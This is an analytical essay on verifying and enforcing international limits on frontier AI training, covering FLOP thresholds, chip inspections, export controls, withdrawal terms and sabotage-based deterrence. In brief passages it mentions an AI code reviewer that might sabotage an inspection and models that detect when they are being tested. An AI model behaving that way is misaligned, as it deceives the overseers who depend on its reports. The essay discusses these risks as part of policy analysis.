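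Developers have already trained many models above the 10²⁴ FLOP limit. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models over the limit by mid-2025. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft puts about 30 models above even 10²⁵, starting with GPT-4. The drafters chose a low limit to allow for unpredictable abilities and for better methods arriving before the agreement took effect. They note that the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 also set limits below what its members already had, and that the naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships to comply.

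The ban applies to new training, so companies could keep running existing models far above the limit. This makes the cap on further training important, since much recent progress has come from work done after pre-training. As worded, the cap applies to each run, so a developer could do a dozen runs just under 10²² FLOP on the same model and exceed the cap in total without asking permission, unless negotiators counted successive runs together.

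Several provisions in the draft protect the use of safe AI, although no article covers access to it. Owners could keep their chips. The inspectorate could authorise larger training runs for purposes such as medicine, self-driving vehicles and safety testing. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal.

These provisions let members use AI they already have but don't oblige anyone to share it, so members could use someone else's model only if its owner agreed. Scher and colleagues mention access to AI infrastructure as a way to attract countries, but don't specify how much or from whom. Even the NPT's vague promise of help goes further. Countries that want benefits in return for restraint would have to negotiate them separately.

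### One inspection, step by step

If a member country had a data centre with 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, its government would first have to declare them. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, it would register every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, listing the location, the type and number of chips, and serial numbers where available. It would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals. Governments could do this now, because it requires only a law and record-keeping.

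Other members would then confirm that the chips are where the government says they are. A site this large is hard to hide because 20,000 H100s, at about 700 watts each, draw 14 megawatts before cooling. Satellites can detect the power lines and heat, sales records show who bought the chips, and inspectors can visit and count them. These methods also work today, but they are less effective for smaller clusters, so Scher and colleagues plan to find the largest ones first.

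| Chips in the cluster (H100s) | Time needed to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Planned deadline for finding it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

Each deadline falls at about the time a cluster of that size could finish a banned run, which leaves almost no room for delay. The timetable also conflicts with the draft itself, which gives governments 120 days to locate every cluster above 16 chips. Scher and colleagues are unsure how easy it would be to find clusters of 1,000 chips, and think clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. They also estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Even the lower number would be enough for 1,000 hidden clusters of 100 chips, each able to break the limit in about four months.

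New chips are easier to track than old ones. So few factories make them that inspectors could follow each chip from production to a declared site. Members would halt production at any factory where inspectors couldn't do this.

Next, the inspectors need to find out what the 20,000 chips are doing. The owner may use them for inference (running a finished model to answer requests) but not for a large training run. With 2025 methods, training requires chips to exchange data much faster than inference does, so inspectors could insist on slow network connections, which would allow inference but make it hard to train a large model across the chips. They could also install cameras and measure power use, heat and network traffic. All of this is possible with existing equipment, but it gives only indirect evidence.

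A secure record made by the chips themselves would be better, but the hardware for it doesn't exist yet. Today's chips probably have security flaws that would let an owner get around the monitoring. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that mechanisms that could resist a capable government would take two to five years to develop. They think engineers could fit these mechanisms to existing chips in one to two years, if inspectors were already tracking the chips. Until then, inspectors would have to stay at the site. If they still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch the chips off, because it is much easier to check that chips are off than to check what they are doing.

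The inspectors would then compare what they see with what the operator has declared. They could rerun some of the declared jobs and check whether the results match. A match would show that a declared job was genuine, but not that the chips did nothing else, so inspectors would also have to account for the chips' total use. If the declared jobs accounted for only 70% of the electricity used, for example, the operator would have to explain the rest. Rerunning jobs doesn't require new chips, but without a trustworthy record from the chips, a careful cheat could declare false jobs that fit the power readings. In June 2026, Scher still listed checks on chip use among the methods that need significant research before anyone can rely on them.

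If a government's figures were inconsistent, any member could challenge them. The accused government would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. If the explanation wasn't good enough, the member that complained could request a challenge inspection of the data centre or another site it suspected. Once the inspection was approved, the government would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. Meanwhile, officials from another member could watch the site and search vehicles leaving it. Each country could face up to 20 of these inspections a year.

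This step needs no new technology, but it has a serious political weakness. The agreement's Executive Council must approve each challenge inspection by consensus, and at first its only members would be the United States and China. Either could therefore block an inspection on its own territory, and could also veto the inspectorate's decisions, presumably including an order to switch off chips. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, countries have no right to refuse a challenge inspection, though Scher notes that no member has ever requested one. Under the draft agreement, the two powers would have to rely mainly on their own intelligence services to catch each other cheating.

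Inspections would also have to become more intrusive as the permitted models improved. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought it wasn't obvious that existing models could bring superintelligence much closer just by running. By June 2026, Scher expected AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement took effect. Inspectors, or software acting for them, would then have to look at what the models were working on, as well as confirming that the chips in the data centre weren't training anything.

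### Verifying limits on research

The draft also restricts research, since better methods would otherwise make the FLOP limits obsolete. The restrictions cover research on more capable or efficient general-purpose AI, on training across scattered sites and on better AI chips. The inspectorate would decide which projects to supervise and which to prohibit. Members couldn't fund, teach or publish prohibited research.

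Scher's 2026 paper lists 28 ways to help enforce such limits. Eight are for uncovering secret projects, twelve for supervising known organisations such as OpenAI, five for checking declared chips, and three for keeping dangerous models and methods from spreading. Five of the 28 are not really verification, such as having leaders publicly declare that secret AI research is a serious offence even if a superior orders it.

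Scher favours automated checks at known organisations. An AI system could read all of a company's code and report only whether the code contained something forbidden, such as a new training algorithm. Human inspectors wouldn't need to see the rest of the code. But the company might trick the system, or the system might sabotage the review. Inspectors would also need proof that the system had reviewed all the code.

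Full-time auditors could work inside the company, as US regulators have done at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Employees from different divisions could also sign regular statements that no forbidden research was under way. These statements would cost little, but Scher thinks they would be ineffective against a highly competent violator. Inspectors could also test new models for unexplained improvements. Because models can increasingly detect when they are being tested, the results could justify an investigation but not prove a violation.

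One of the most useful checks would be to review the code of large training runs for unfamiliar methods. A hidden group might discover a better method with a few chips, but it would need many more to get the full benefit, and inspectors would know about most of the large clusters. The group would have to reveal its method to use it on those clusters. Code review wouldn't stop a group with a large enough data centre of its own.

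Inspectors could also restrict chips to running approved models. The closest precedent, software meant to stop people from copying films and music, has a poor record.

Scher would rely most on whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to find secret projects. The draft agreement would protect people who report violations in good faith, along with their families. It would cancel any contract that prevented them from speaking, and members would offer them asylum. The IAEA's safeguards have no comparable protection. Scher also suggests rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments may see this as paying citizens to betray their country. Asylum is also of little use to someone in a military laboratory who can't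 leave the country.

Inspectors could also interview researchers, search premises under international warrants and run sting operations. They could give polygraph tests, although scientists haven't established that these are reliable for screening people.

Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem. A hidden group could develop many new methods on fewer than eight H100s, and Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small. Secret projects become even harder to detect when AI systems can do the research, because they need fewer people, and so fewer people might report them. The one advantage of this automation is that monitoring AI systems closely raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people closely.

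A ban could slow research a lot even if inspectors missed some of it, because most researchers and investors obey the law. Scher guesses that the effort going into frontier AI research would fall to between 1 and 10% of its earlier level, but calls this guess speculative. If effort fell to 10% and progress slowed in proportion, research that used to cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third in one year would take ten years to do so. Progress might slow less than this, because the remaining researchers could concentrate on the most promising ideas, and AI systems could replace some of those who left.

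Scher is uncertain overall and gives reasons for both optimism and pessimism. Scher also warns that governments could misuse these powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. The draft would let officials interview researchers and track where they work, and an authoritarian government might welcome an international justification for doing that.

### When an inspector learns too much

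Even a reliable inspection may be unacceptable if it reveals too much. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that two features of a technology affect whether states can agree to limit it. One is how easily an outsider can tell its military uses from its civilian ones. If they look alike, inspectors have to examine them more closely. The other is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. If its use is widespread, close inspection reveals secrets unrelated to the agreement.

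They tested this on 24 military technologies, some of which changed category over time.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Military and civilian versions look different** | Long-range missiles from the 1970s: agreements with various kinds of monitoring | Warships and aircraft: agreements with limited inspection |
| **Military and civilian versions look alike** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspection | Drones, cyber weapons and modern satellites: almost no agreements |

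Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom-right category the "dead zone" because any inspection good enough to catch cheating would reveal too much. In a drone factory, for example, an inspector looking for armed drones might also learn how the company builds its commercial ones and how many military drones the country could produce in a war. Nuclear technology doesn't have this problem because it has few uses, so an inspector in a nuclear power station learns little about the country's tanks or aircraft.

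Limits on a technology can also become easier to verify over time. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union tried to freeze their missile forces and failed, partly because military missiles and space rockets looked similar. By the 1970s both countries kept their missiles in underground silos and launched their space rockets from above-ground sites, which made the two easier to tell apart.

Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the dead zone in their chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). The same model can help a company plan deliveries and an army plan an attack. They argue that to verify limits on a model, inspectors would probably have to see its algorithms, its training data and how its owner uses it. They therefore consider an "IAEA for AI" fundamentally flawed. They propose that leading states and companies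 form a cartel that makes military AI recognisable, for instance by running it on distinct hardware. This might help with later limits on AI weapons, but it would do little to control a civilian model that can help terrorists make a pathogen.

The draft agreement shows how serious the secrecy problem could be. Anyone training a model with more than 10²² FLOP would have to show the inspectorate the code and data, and the inspectorate would pass everything it learned, unfiltered, to the United States and China. A developer in France or India would in effect be showing its methods to its two strongest competitors. The inspectorate would also be a major target for spies, because it would hold many of the dangerous methods the agreement is meant to stop from spreading. Scher and colleagues accept that verification risks leaking sensitive information, but think racing to superintelligence is worse.

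However, the draft avoids part of Vaynman and Volpe's problem. It bans large training runs whatever their purpose, so inspectors only have to tell training from inference and large runs from small ones, not military AI from civilian AI. They may be able to do this from network speeds and power use, without reading any code. This works less well if the agreement allows some frontier training, or if inspectors have to check what finished models are doing. A complete ban on frontier training may therefore be easier to verify than a rule that permits it for approved purposes, though governments would have to give up more.

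### Baker's case for preparing early

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) is more hopeful. It examines how governments verified agreements against the spread of nuclear weapons, US-Soviet and US-Russian limits on weapons, and bans on nuclear tests. For each kind of agreement, the strongest widely used verification system had no known major failures and detected the few known attempts at serious cheating. Earlier and weaker systems did fail, including the one that missed Iraq's secret programme. The record also can't include violations that nobody discovered.

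Governments also accepted inspections that might once have seemed impossible. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were, which is probably at least as sensitive as the location of a data centre. Under their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could stay outside a former missile factory and weigh, and sometimes X-ray, large vehicles as they left. This let them check for banned missiles without seeing how the factory worked.

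Baker thinks similar preparation could reduce the secrecy, cost and legal difficulties of checking AI chips to levels that governments accepted for nuclear weapons. Engineers would have to develop affordable, secure checks that don't expose the owner's data. Baker's rough calculations suggest that the inspections themselves would then cost about the same as nuclear nonproliferation inspections, or less.

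Governments would also have to start with a limited system that they could quickly expand. The strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones. Nonproliferation inspections first covered only research reactors, and the superpowers inspected intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones.

The disagreement with Vaynman and Volpe is therefore largely about engineering. They assume an inspector must see sensitive material to verify an AI agreement, while Baker hopes for a device that can confirm compliance without revealing anything else. If engineers can build one that both sides trust, large training runs may leave the dead zone. But three years after Baker wrote, these checks were still not ready for use. Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on secure chip mechanisms in the year or so before their draft.

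Baker's argument also covers only training on large numbers of specialised chips. It doesn't help much with research, where a violation may consist of a few people, or a few copies of a model, working on an idea. It also doesn't show that governments will accept the checks. Baker noted in 2023 that governments gave AI security a fairly low priority and would probably tolerate less intrusion than they had for nuclear weapons.

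Governments could begin with the checks that reveal the least. Scher and colleagues describe one path in which the United States and China would first tell each other confidentially where their data centres are and how much capacity they have, and give notice of large training runs. Neither would hand over weights or algorithms. They would jointly test ways of checking chip use before the limits took effect, so that each could find out what the other's inspectors could learn.

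## Dealing with states that stay outside or leave

Inspectors can check only the countries that let them in. A country that stays outside an agreement, or leaves it, could build the AI that members have given up. Members would first try to keep chips from that country, and some proposals allow for sabotage or even military strikes if that fails.

### The few companies that make AI chips

US companies, mainly Nvidia, design most advanced AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the processors in a couple of plants. TSMC depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on a chip. The chips also need very fast memory, which comes mostly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. The MIRI Technical Governance Team thinks that if the United States, China and their close allies cooperated, no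 outside country could realistically produce state-of-the-art AI hardware.

Belfield would start with a smaller group of countries, since the companies at the narrowest points in the chip supply chain are all in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. These governments would also need to restrict only a few products. Belfield and his co-authors estimated that the most advanced AI chips make up less than 1% of high-end chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips.

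### Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement adapts the NPT's rule that nuclear exports to countries without nuclear weapons must be under safeguards. Members would not export large quantities of the most advanced chips to a country unless an International AI Agency had found that the country met the agency's safeguards. To qualify, a country would have to regulate its frontier developers to the agency's standards and keep track of its chips. A country that failed could improve its rules and ask to be assessed again.

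Access to chips is a good reward because it has to be renewed. A country can stockpile uranium fuel for years, but AI chips improve so quickly that a stockpile soon stops being competitive. Members would also have a selfish reason to enforce the rule, because they wouldn't want their own companies to lose business to a "compute haven", a country that attracts AI developers with lax regulation.

Belfield would introduce the agreement in stages, beginning with a register of who owns which chips. Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta could supply enough information to start it. Next, each company that handled a chip would be responsible for it until the next company took over, and auditors would make random checks. Engineers would then build controls into the chips. Members would wait until the last stage to withhold chips from countries that had refused to take part.

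One of the built-in controls would confirm a chip's location. A trusted server sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so every extra 1,000 kilometres adds about 10 milliseconds to the round trip. A smuggler can delay the reply but not speed it up, so a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. Another control would make a chip slow down or stop unless it regularly received a signed permission.

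Belfield expected the agency to consist of US allies, without China. He still considered his agreement less hostile to China than the existing export controls, because it would give China a way to earn access. But China could earn that access only if the agency were willing to certify non-members. China would also have to follow rules it had no part in writing.

### Chip controls in late 2026

Belfield sees the US export controls of October 2022 as the start of such a regime. The recent history of the controls shows how hard it is to use access to chips as a reward.

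In 2025 President Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell its H200, a powerful chip for training and running AI models, to approved Chinese customers. *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (Reuters, carried by AsiaOne, 2026) reports that US officials began reviewing applications individually in January 2026 and approved sales to ten Chinese companies. The terms included security conditions and a 25% tariff on the chips as they passed through the United States, which is very different from exchanging chips for good AI regulation. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said the head of the US export control office pressed staff to approve sales faster.

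The Chinese government then limited the imports itself. In August it was admitting H200s case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that each company's allowance was thought to be up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. By November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then stopped shipping them without explanation.

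Chinese companies wanted more computing power, but their government also wanted to depend less on American technology. This is a problem for Belfield's plan because a reward doesn't work if a government refuses it, and a government has good reason to refuse if it expects the supplier to cut it off one day.

China has obtained many chips that US rules were meant to keep out. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips have reached the country, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Allowing for cooling and other equipment, that much power would run between one and two million H100s, at or above the top of the range that Scher and colleagues gave for smuggling in 2025. As recently as 2024, Belfield wrote that most assessments considered smuggling relatively small.

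Chinese companies could also rent restricted chips in other countries. On 19 November 2026, a rule from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed much of this gap. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on physical shipments.

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo, or to their foreign subsidiaries. Computing power is significant above 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed. This is about 760 H100s, at 15,840 units each. Data centres that already exceed this limit have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also formally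 removed most of the abandoned AI diffusion rule, including its category for model weights.

A limit of 760 H100s would seriously hamper a company training a frontier model, but it is loose by the standards of MIRI's draft treaty. At 40% of their maximum speed, that many chips could reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in less than six weeks. A company can also run finished models at many separate sites, each below the 760-chip limit. SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese laboratories may respond by training at home and running their models abroad.

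The rule also requires licences for most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the Commerce Secretary sees a "higher-than-normal risk" of chips passing through these countries to others. None of the five is under a US arms embargo, and the rule restricts them partly because of what other people might do on their territory. Critics of the NPT had a similar grievance when they complained about haves and have-nots.

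China's own chips are replacing some of Nvidia's. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reported in June that the two Chinese companies were set to dominate the country's AI server market. The Straits Times (2026) reports in *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* that Huawei's next main AI chip, the Ascend 960, is due to go on sale in 2027. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) notes that Huawei has brought the training version forward by nine months but admits that it can't make enough chips to meet demand, so it could dominate the Chinese market while China remains badly short of chips.

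### How long exclusion can last

Belfield says China had been trying to build its own chip industry for decades, so the controls didn't create that ambition. They probably helped Huawei find customers, since Chinese companies that can't rely on Nvidia have to buy from someone else. But the AI boom would have increased demand for Huawei's chips anyway, so it is hard to say how much of Huawei's progress is due to the controls. Allowing sales again didn't reverse the shift toward Chinese chips, because by then the Chinese government was limiting imports.

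Blocking chip sales to a country gives its own manufacturers more customers, while blocking sales of chip-making equipment makes it harder for them to supply those customers. An agreement that has to last should therefore give priority to controlling the equipment. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published with the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, does this. Inspectors would normally approve sales of AI chips between members, but would approve equipment sales only after considering whether the buyer might divert the equipment or leave the treaty.

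Most countries have no prospect of making advanced chips, so members could deny them chips for as long as every supplier cooperated. China is the supplier least likely to cooperate. If it stayed outside an agreement, it could eventually sell Huawei's chips to every country the members had refused. It has few chips to export while it can't meet demand from its own companies, but nobody can reliably predict how long that shortage will last. A version of Belfield's agreement without China might therefore work against small countries for some years and then fail against nearly all of them.

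Old chips also remain more useful than the argument about stockpiles suggests. A country with ageing chips falls behind the frontier, but it may need only a fixed capability, such as expert help with a biological weapon. Suppose that each year a tenth of its chips fail and better methods cut the computation needed for that capability by two-thirds. After three years, 73% of the chips would still work, but they could do as much towards that capability as about 20 times the original stock could at the start.

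If a ban on research slowed the improvement to a tenth of that speed, as Scher guesses it might, the better methods would roughly offset the failures, and the country's position would hardly change in three years. So if members want to keep outsiders from reaching a fixed capability, stopping better methods from reaching them matters at least as much as stopping new chips.

### MIRI's case that some countries can stay out

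Some people object to a halt on superintelligence because a single reckless country outside it could undo everyone else's restraint. The MIRI Technical Governance Team accepts that this could happen and lists less direct dangers too. Companies in member countries might move forbidden research abroad. A few experienced researchers could make a big difference to a foreign project. Firms that face no safety rules could undercut companies in member countries, which would then lobby for their countries to leave. Small countries might also stay out because monitoring outsiders is expensive relative to the size of their economies.

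The team's plan for states outside the agreement depends on which countries join. If the United States, China and the other countries with many advanced chips are members, the rest of the world has little computing power. The founding members would pay for most of the early monitoring, and countries that joined later could use the members' computing clusters, under supervision, for socially beneficial purposes. Poorer countries would also get technical help.

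Under the draft treaty, inspectors would normally refuse sales of AI chips and chip-making equipment to non-members. Sales of other chips made with a 28-nanometre or newer process would need their approval. The 28-nanometre process dates from around 2011 and is now common in ordinary electronics. These controls are far broader than those in Belfield's plan, which leaves almost all chips unrestricted. They would give outsiders a stronger reason to join, but also a stronger reason to buy from anyone who offered an alternative, and they could disrupt outsiders' trade in cars, phones and medical equipment.

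The MIRI team also suggests banning imports of AI services from non-members. If the members included the largest economies, a developer that moved abroad to avoid the rules would lose most of its customers. But customs officers can't easily inspect an online service, so each member government would have to stop its own companies from buying it.

The draft's ban on helping with prohibited research would apply in every country and is meant to cover people who move abroad. A researcher who joined a forbidden project in a non-member country would risk arrest in any member country, which matters more to someone who has family there or wants to travel. Members would also pay for former AI developers to work on safer research, partly to make it more expensive for anyone else to hire them. Western governments funded civilian work for Soviet weapons scientists in the 1990s for much the same reason.

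Few people may have the skills that matter most. The treaty draft quotes David Luan, who said in 2025, when he headed an Amazon AI laboratory, that he would trust fewer than 150 people with the money to develop a frontier model. Members could keep in touch with a group that small, but Luan was counting only the very best people. States outside the agreement will also need fewer experts as more AI systems do research themselves.

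The plan is most convincing when the countries outside it have few chips, and much less convincing if either the United States or China stays out. The MIRI team concedes that research in non-member countries could eventually cancel out the members' advantage in computing power, though it expects a poorly equipped country to need many years. As a precaution, the draft lets the head of the inspectorate lower the limits on training immediately, for up to 30 days, but the lower limits wouldn't bind the non-member country whose research prompted them.

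### Protective actions as a last resort

If an outsider still tried to build superintelligence, the draft would allow members to stop it by force. These "protective actions" include hacking to sabotage AI development, seizing chips, and destroying AI hardware in a military attack.

Before attacking, a member would need credible evidence that a country or group was developing superintelligence or was about to start. Except in an emergency, it would first have to try other measures, such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. The attack would have to be necessary and proportionate, and the member would have to limit harm to civilians where practical. It couldn't use the attack to take territory or overthrow a government. It would publish its reasons, its targets and the conditions under which it would stop.

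These restrictions are serious, but the member that attacks would judge for itself whether it had met them, and the treaty's Executive Council would review the attack only afterwards. The evidence might also be weaker than it sounds, because the draft presumes that anyone who exceeds its training limits without permission is aiming at superintelligence. A non-member that trained another model the size of DeepSeek-V3 for harmless reasons could become a target, though a member would still have to show that an attack was proportionate.

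Members would promise not to treat a properly conducted protective action as an act of aggression. A country that has not signed the treaty would not be bound by that promise and would probably regard an attack on its data centres as an act of war. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to cases where "an armed attack occurs", and lawyers disagree about how long before an attack a state may act.

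The MIRI team cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how governments can respond to dangerous weapons programmes. North Korea is a worrying example because it has nuclear weapons despite severe sanctions. The world has so far survived nine nuclear-armed states, but MIRI believes one uncontrolled superintelligence could kill everyone, so its agreement would have to prevent every such failure.

### Deterrence in *Superintelligence Strategy*

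Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect great powers to renounce dangerous AI by treaty. They argue that armed forces want the capabilities a moratorium would stop, and that governments couldn't check whether rivals were complying. They also reject an American project to build superintelligence first, because they expect China would respond before it succeeded. They propose instead that the great powers deter one another and jointly deny dangerous AI to "rogue actors".

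The joint effort has three parts. For "compute security", governments would keep track of advanced chips, investigate smuggling, and require features that reveal a chip's location. They would also confirm that owners had destroyed chips declared obsolete. "Information security" means protecting model weights from theft and leaks. "AI security" means preventing people with legitimate access to a model from misusing it. Companies that make synthetic DNA already screen orders for known pathogens, and AI companies could similarly check their customers and refuse dangerous requests.

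The deterrence between great powers is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If a country close to superintelligence loses control of the system, its rivals are in danger, and if it keeps control, it may be able to dominate them. Either way, they have reason to stop the project before it succeeds, and a government that foresees this has less reason to start one.

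Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of increasingly severe responses to another state's AI project. Spies would first gather information about the project. Insiders or hackers could then secretly corrupt its training data or make its chips fail more often. Open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants come next, followed by missile strikes on data centres and finally wider hostilities. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, is an example of covert sabotage, the second step.

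The project would be hard to defend. A data centre above ground can't withstand hypersonic missiles. Building one underground could take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and rivals could sabotage it during construction. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore think MAIM already describes the situation between the great powers, whether or not they sign an agreement.

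### Unclear thresholds, hidden progress and escalation

Deterrence works best when each side knows what would provoke the other. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI systems may take over research task by task, with no obvious point at which a project becomes intolerable. One government might draw the line at a very large training run and another at AI that conducts research without people. Hendrycks and colleagues list defining such thresholds among the "wicked problems" of AI, which are open-ended and have no lasting technical solution. They want rivals to spell out the escalation ladder in advance and make their readiness to act common knowledge. This would clarify how each side might respond, but they would still have to agree on what would trigger a response.

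It may also be hard to tell how far a rival has got. Satellites can find a large data centre but can't show whether the people inside have discovered a better training method. Hendrycks and colleagues think espionage is easy for now, since a single unknown flaw in the iPhone or the office messaging program Slack would be enough to spy on most AI companies. Spying will get harder if the companies follow the group's security advice. The group also suggests that governments use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, perhaps with automated code checks like those Scher favours.

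This weakens their case against a moratorium. They reject one because governments can't verify it, but MAIM also depends on knowing what a rival is doing. Under MAIM, a government can sabotage a project on suspicion, without proving anything to other countries. Deterrence can therefore work with worse information, but mistakes are more likely. Inspections good enough to prevent those mistakes would also make a treaty much easier to verify.

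The greatest danger is that sabotage leads to war. The victim may not know who was responsible or whether more attacks will follow. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore propose that states develop better cyberattacks, to avoid the need for missiles, and put large data centres far from cities. They also want rivals to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services, but this is hard because one data centre can train a frontier model and serve hospitals in the same week.

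Sabotage is also a weaker deterrent than a nuclear counterattack. A country that launches nuclear missiles expects to be destroyed, while one that starts a forbidden AI project risks losing a training run and some equipment. It would keep its researchers and could try again, perhaps somewhere better hidden. Its rivals might then have to attack repeatedly, and each attack could provoke retaliation. Hendrycks and colleagues hope the fear of sabotage will persuade governments to become more open with each other, and they don't intend the standoff to last for decades.

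A treaty could help with the problem of thresholds by setting a limit, such as 10²⁴ FLOP, that the great powers agree on. Each would then know what the others considered a violation, and a government that crossed the limit could hardly claim surprise. The limit wouldn't reveal hidden projects, and the threat of sabotage would remain dangerous. But MAIM and a treaty are less opposed than Hendrycks and colleagues suggest, since MIRI's draft treaty also ultimately relies on sabotage.

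### A member that leaves with its chips

Suppose a medium-sized country joins an agreement and receives 20,000 H100s, training for 200 engineers and access to models hosted abroad. Some years later, it gives notice that it is leaving and will keep the chips. The other members cut off its access to the hosted models.

Under terms like those of the NPT, a country could leave after three months and keep everything. But MIRI's draft requires 12 months' notice, during which inspectors would remove or permanently disable every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, along with any advanced chip-making equipment. A country that kept its chips would break these terms, but the other members would still have to decide how to respond.

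| What the country keeps | What the other members can still do |
| --- | --- |
| 20,000 chips and the buildings that house them | Refuse replacements and spare parts, watch the site by satellite, and sabotage or attack it as a last resort |
| 200 trained engineers | Offer them jobs or asylum, and forbid their own citizens to help the project |
| Downloaded open-weight models, and answers saved from the hosted ones | Keep newer models from being published or distilled |
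| Its own data, electricity and customers | Refuse to buy its AI services and impose sanctions |
| Trade with any supplier outside the agreement | Put pressure on that supplier |

These measures work at different speeds. The loss of hosted models would hurt hospitals and businesses the same day, but it would hardly slow a project that already had its own chips and staff. Some of its engineers might leave within months, and its chips would wear out over several years.

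At 40% of their maximum speed, the 20,000 H100s could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in a day and a half, and 10²⁶ FLOP, about the size of the largest training runs of 2025, in just under five months. If the country expelled the inspectors on the day it gave notice, it could finish a run of that size well before the 12 months were over. Sanctions would probably be too slow to prevent it. The members would have to sabotage the project, attack it, accept the result or persuade the government to change its mind.

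The members would have better choices if they had prepared before the country joined. If they had supplied 1,000 chips instead of 20,000, the larger run would take about eight years, although the country could still reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a month. They could have kept the chips in a data centre abroad and reserved capacity there for the country. Or, once engineers had made such controls secure, they could have supplied chips that need regular permission to keep working. Each of these precautions would leave the country more exposed to a supplier that broke its promises.

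A country might leave to build a forbidden model, or because the leaders never delivered the benefits they had promised. MIRI's exit terms are the same in both cases, so a country with a genuine grievance would have to surrender its chips to the members that had let it down. An agreement could let an independent panel hear such complaints during the year's notice and order the leaders to deliver what they owe. Otherwise, a cautious government might decide it was safer never to join.

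If the United States or China left, the other members could do much less. Either country would have far more chips, its own developers and at least part of the industry needed to make more hardware. Inspectors could hardly remove its data centres against its will, and an attack could start a war between nuclear powers. The remaining members would have only the threat of sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe and whatever they had learned about the country's AI projects while it was a member.

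## Whether governments would agree

Expulsion and sabotage matter only once an agreement exists. By early December 2026, neither the United States nor China had accepted any international limit on building more capable AI, though they had agreed to talk and to warn each other about serious incidents. Most other governments would have to decide whether to accept rules written by the two countries furthest ahead in AI.

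### What each group would gain and give up

The United States would gain the most from a pure nonproliferation agreement, because it would keep its best systems and fewer foreign hackers and terrorists would get comparable ones. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says attackers are already using "dangerous" Chinese models (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In return, the United States would lose some sales, pay for much of the benefit sharing and let inspectors check how its companies guard their models. If the agreement also limited the leading countries, the United States could lose its lead. President Trump seems to think the lead is all that matters. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

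China could gain access to more chips and a recognised place among the countries allowed to hold advanced AI. Its leaders also have their own worries about the technology. *The AI accord leaves weapons out* (Mahmood, 2026) reports a warning from China's top spy chief that AI seriously threatens the Communist Party's rule. But China would have to admit foreign inspectors, stop its companies from publishing their most capable models, and perhaps accept second place permanently. Joining an exclusive group would also be awkward because China publicly favours "fair and equitable" rules with the UN as the main channel (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026).

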